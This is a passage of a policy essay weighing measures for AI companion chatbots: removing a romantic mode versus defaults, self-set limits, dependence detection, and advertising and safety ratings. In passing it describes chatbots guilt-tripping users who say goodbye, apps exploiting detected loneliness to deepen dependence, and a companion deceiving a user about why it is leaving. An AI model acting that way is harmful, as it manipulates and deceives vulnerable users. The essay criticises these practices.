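|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 20 | 2 | 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 2 | −0.9 |
| Default that users can switch off | 12 | 0.2 | 0.05 × 12 − 0.95 × 0.2 | +0.41 |

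Among 1,000 users, removing the mode would benefit 50 people by a total of 1,000 points but harm the other 950 by a total of 1,900. Turning it off by default would benefit the 50 less, by a total of 600 points, because some of them would turn it back on. It would harm the others by a total of 190 points, because they would only have to change a setting.

Removal breaks even when 20p equals 2(1 − p), or when p is about 9.1%. The default is still better at that point, and removal becomes the better choice only when p passes about 18.4%. The test compares a measure with doing nothing, so a company that applies it only to removal could miss a milder measure that does more good.

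The result also depends on whom the company counts in p. Someone who spends three hours a night in the romantic mode may have thought about it carefully and decided the evenings are worth it. If the company counts all such people as mistaken, hard paternalism will look like the correction of an error.

### What the sum leaves out

The test only adds up gains and losses, so it doesn't account for rights. Under the test, a large enough B would justify taking the mode from 950 adults who understand it to help 50 others. Quong would object that those adults are entitled to run their own lives, whatever the total.

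An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed. An average loss of 2 points could mean that every user loses 2 points, or that one user in 25 loses 50 and the others lose nothing. Nadia, who has built her mornings around Tom, would be that one user. The test also counts all lost profit against a measure, but the profit an app makes when its chatbot makes departing users feel guilty is no reason to let the practice continue.

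Nobody knows the values of p, B and C. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on companions as mixed, with effects that appear to depend on the user, the chatbot's design and how people use it. We can still use the test to work out what someone would have to believe to support a measure. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. If only those users stood to gain from removing a feature, their average gain would have to be over 660 times each other user's loss to justify the removal. The gain might be that large if removal prevented suicides among them, but not if it only meant they stayed up late less often.

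Defaults have a different weakness, because the people most at risk may be the first to override them. Suppose that ten of the 50 people would gain 60 points each without the romantic mode and the other 40 would gain 10 each, which keeps the average at 20. If the ten turn the mode back on and the 40 leave it off, four in five people have kept the default, but it achieves only 400 of the possible 1,000 points. The default still passes the test, at +0.21, even though the ten people most at risk gain nothing from it.

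There seem to be no published data on who switches such defaults off, but some people may have good reasons to do so. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein makes the same point about people who reject nudges, though he thinks very strong evidence of harm might justify a ban. Critics worry about the move from nudges to bans. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* complains that behavioural economists' journal articles contain proposals ranging "from mild to downright intrusive". Each step needs its own justification because, as with the invented app, the numbers that support a default can count against removal.

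### Which defaults to choose

*AI Chatbots* (2026), by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), proposes restrictive defaults for adults as well as minors. Unless the user chose otherwise, a chatbot would flatter less, seem less human, avoid romantic and sexual conversation, and not ask follow-on questions. Users would need an account to unlock "intimate functionalities". Everyone would get a break reminder every two hours, a usage summary after each session and an easy exit. JCOTS would apply these rules to general assistants too, citing a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who use AI for emotional support use a chatbot marketed for companionship.

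Some of these defaults would inconvenience users much more than others. Few people would miss the flattery, and an adult who wants romance can turn it on once. But the commission counts personal pronouns as a human-like feature, and a chatbot that avoided saying "I" would be awkward even when answering questions about spreadsheets. If nearly everyone changes a default, it protects few people, and some of those who keep it may not have found the setting.

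JCOTS acknowledges that there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. It recommends legislation anyway, because some users have suffered extreme harm and because legislators waited too long for proof about social media. It also wants companies to report incidents and the data to be reviewed after a year. This is a reasonable case for measures that have few downsides if they don't work, but it would be a poor case for removing features. The commission wants to take very little away from adults, mainly obstructive exits and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

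In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox and colleagues recommend that companions have secure, undemanding personalities by default. Such a companion would respond supportively when a user is busy, welcome news about friends and avoid expressing fear or suffering that makes users feel they must protect it. The paper presents its claims about harm mostly as hypotheses to test, but this default would take little away from most users, and those who want a jealous character could still ask for one.

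Knox and colleagues also make a riskier suggestion, that a companion might eventually leave to pursue other interests, as some Tamagotchi virtual pets did once their owners had raised them. This could spare users the guilt of ending the relationship. But suppose Tom tells Nadia he is going travelling when the company that makes him has actually decided she is too attached. The company has then removed her companion and disguised its own decision as his. This would fail Thaler and Sunstein's publicity test, unless Nadia had chosen a story with an ending.

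### Limits that users set for themselves

Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. When he hears the song, he begs for release. The crew refuse, but they are not being paternalistic, because they are acting with his permission.

*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users' opinions, found that some users wanted usage caps and clearly labelled modes that would show when ChatGPT was inclined to agree with them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends that people who want to stop altogether have portable data, control over the chatbot's memory, and technical and emotional help with leaving.

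The difficulty comes when users change their minds. Suppose Nadia limits herself on Sunday to an hour a day with Tom. On Wednesday one of her patients dies, and when the hour is up she wants to keep talking. The company has to decide whether to enforce the limit or lift it. Knox and colleagues distinguish between serving a person's first-order agency, roughly what they want now, and their second-order agency, the wants they would like to have. Their example is giving a cigarette to someone who craves one but also wants to quit. This distinction seems to favour enforcing the limit Nadia set on Sunday.

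But the earlier self isn't always wiser. Odysseus knew the song would destroy his judgment and that the danger would soon pass, but Nadia didn't know on Sunday what would happen on Wednesday. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a woman who asks her doctor in advance to withhold anaesthesia during labour and then demands it. By then she knows how much labour hurts, which she could only guess before. A second-order wish can also come from shame, as when a man wants to stop wanting an AI companion only because his brother laughs at him.

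Good design can avoid much of this conflict. The app could apply a stricter limit at once and a looser one the next morning, so that users can always change their minds but not on impulse. When Nadia sets her limit, the app could ask what should happen on a bad day, and she might allow herself one extra hour a week. Limits could expire after a month unless she renews them, and they should never block access to crisis support.

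### Limits triggered by signs of dependence

Someone who doesn't think they have a problem won't set a limit. A company could instead look for signs of dependence and restrict only the users who show them. One of the Virginia bills that JCOTS studied would require large chatbot operators to identify users who are becoming emotionally dependent and reduce the risk to them. The commission's recommendations don't include this duty.

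Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Still Rational Actors?* that a single notice can't protect people from an influence that builds up over months. They say companies should watch for signs such as exclusive dependence on the chatbot and isolation from other people, and increase protection as the signs accumulate. Companies could interrupt conversations, impose cooling-off periods, refer users to human support or restrict use late at night.

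Limits like these leave most users unrestricted. Suppose the invented app's software detects 80% of the 50 people at risk, wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, and removes the romantic mode for everyone it flags. The 40 people correctly flagged gain 20 points each, and the 95 wrongly flagged lose 2 each. The average gain across all 1,000 users is 0.61 points, compared with 0.41 for the default. But 95 of the 135 flagged users are not at risk, and the software has to monitor everyone. If each user loses just 0.2 points from being monitored, the advantage over the default disappears.

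Real software may do worse, because dependence closely resembles ordinary attachment. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that dependence may go together with seeing the chatbot as a genuine companion, confiding in it and trusting it, but many contented users do the same. For example, a limit on long conversations at three in the morning would also restrict a night nurse like Nadia on her day off.

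Monitoring also gives the company information it could misuse. Xin and colleagues describe "vulnerability capture", in which companion apps detect that a user is lonely or about to leave and respond with support that deepens the user's dependence. Software that detects loneliness to protect people could be used the same way, so any duty to detect dependence should come with a ban on using the results for marketing or to increase engagement.

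Even an accurate warning can stigmatise, because a user who is told she seems dependent can hardly prove otherwise. *My Boyfriend is AI* found that companion users stressed that they had chosen their relationships and rejected the idea that these were pathological. The paper suggests building on the advice that experienced users already give each other. Xin and colleagues offer another way to reduce the stigma, which is to treat vulnerability as something everyone has to some degree and in some situations. A company could then explain a pause by citing the length of the conversation, without commenting on the user's character.

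Agarwal and colleagues propose stricter rules for chatbots in riskier roles, such as romantic partners. These rules wouldn't require monitoring individuals. But users of other kinds of chatbot also reported disruption to their lives, so a chatbot's role is only a rough guide to the danger.

A company may do more without asking when there are stronger signs that a user is at risk. Heavy use or frequently confiding in the chatbot could justify a private message offering to set a limit. To impose a limit, the company needs evidence that the user can't stop, such as repeated failed attempts to quit, and must give her a way to contest it. A stated plan for suicide justifies intervening at once.

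### What companies gain from attachment

Even with these measures, a company may still earn more from users who are attached. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) proposes three measures that act on companies directly. Goutbeek wrote the paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, to influence the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act.

The first is to restrict advertising on chatbots that people use for emotional support. Goutbeek argues that a company funded by subscriptions pays for the computing behind every reply, so its ideal customer gets a lot of value from little use. Advertising reverses this incentive because longer and more intimate conversations bring in more money. Subscriptions still give companies some reason to encourage attachment, since attached users are less likely to cancel.

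A ban on advertising could also take free companions away from people who can't afford to pay. Goutbeek replies that chatbots with real medical benefits belong in the health system, and that losing free access to support that doesn't work is no special injustice. This reply overlooks people who simply enjoy a chatbot's company. His fallback, a ban on paid influence inside a chatbot's answers, would take much less away from users.

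His second proposal is a duty of care based on how people actually use a chatbot, regardless of how companies market it. It would forbid chatbots from guilt-tripping users who say goodbye, and require companies to let users take their data with them and to plan for the end of the service. Knox and colleagues propose that companies publish such a plan at launch. It might include insurance to keep the servers running or a commitment to hand the companion over to another organisation.

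Finally, Goutbeek wants independent safety ratings modelled on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested cars and published the results since 1997. Euro NCAP can't ban a car, but when the Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer withdrew it. One study found that the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars.

Chatbots are harder to rate than cars, because the same warm manner may comfort one user and harm another. But testers could measure how a chatbot responds to a goodbye, whether it recognises a crisis and whether it claims to be human. Adults who knew the results could still choose a poorly rated chatbot, just as drivers could still buy a poorly rated car.
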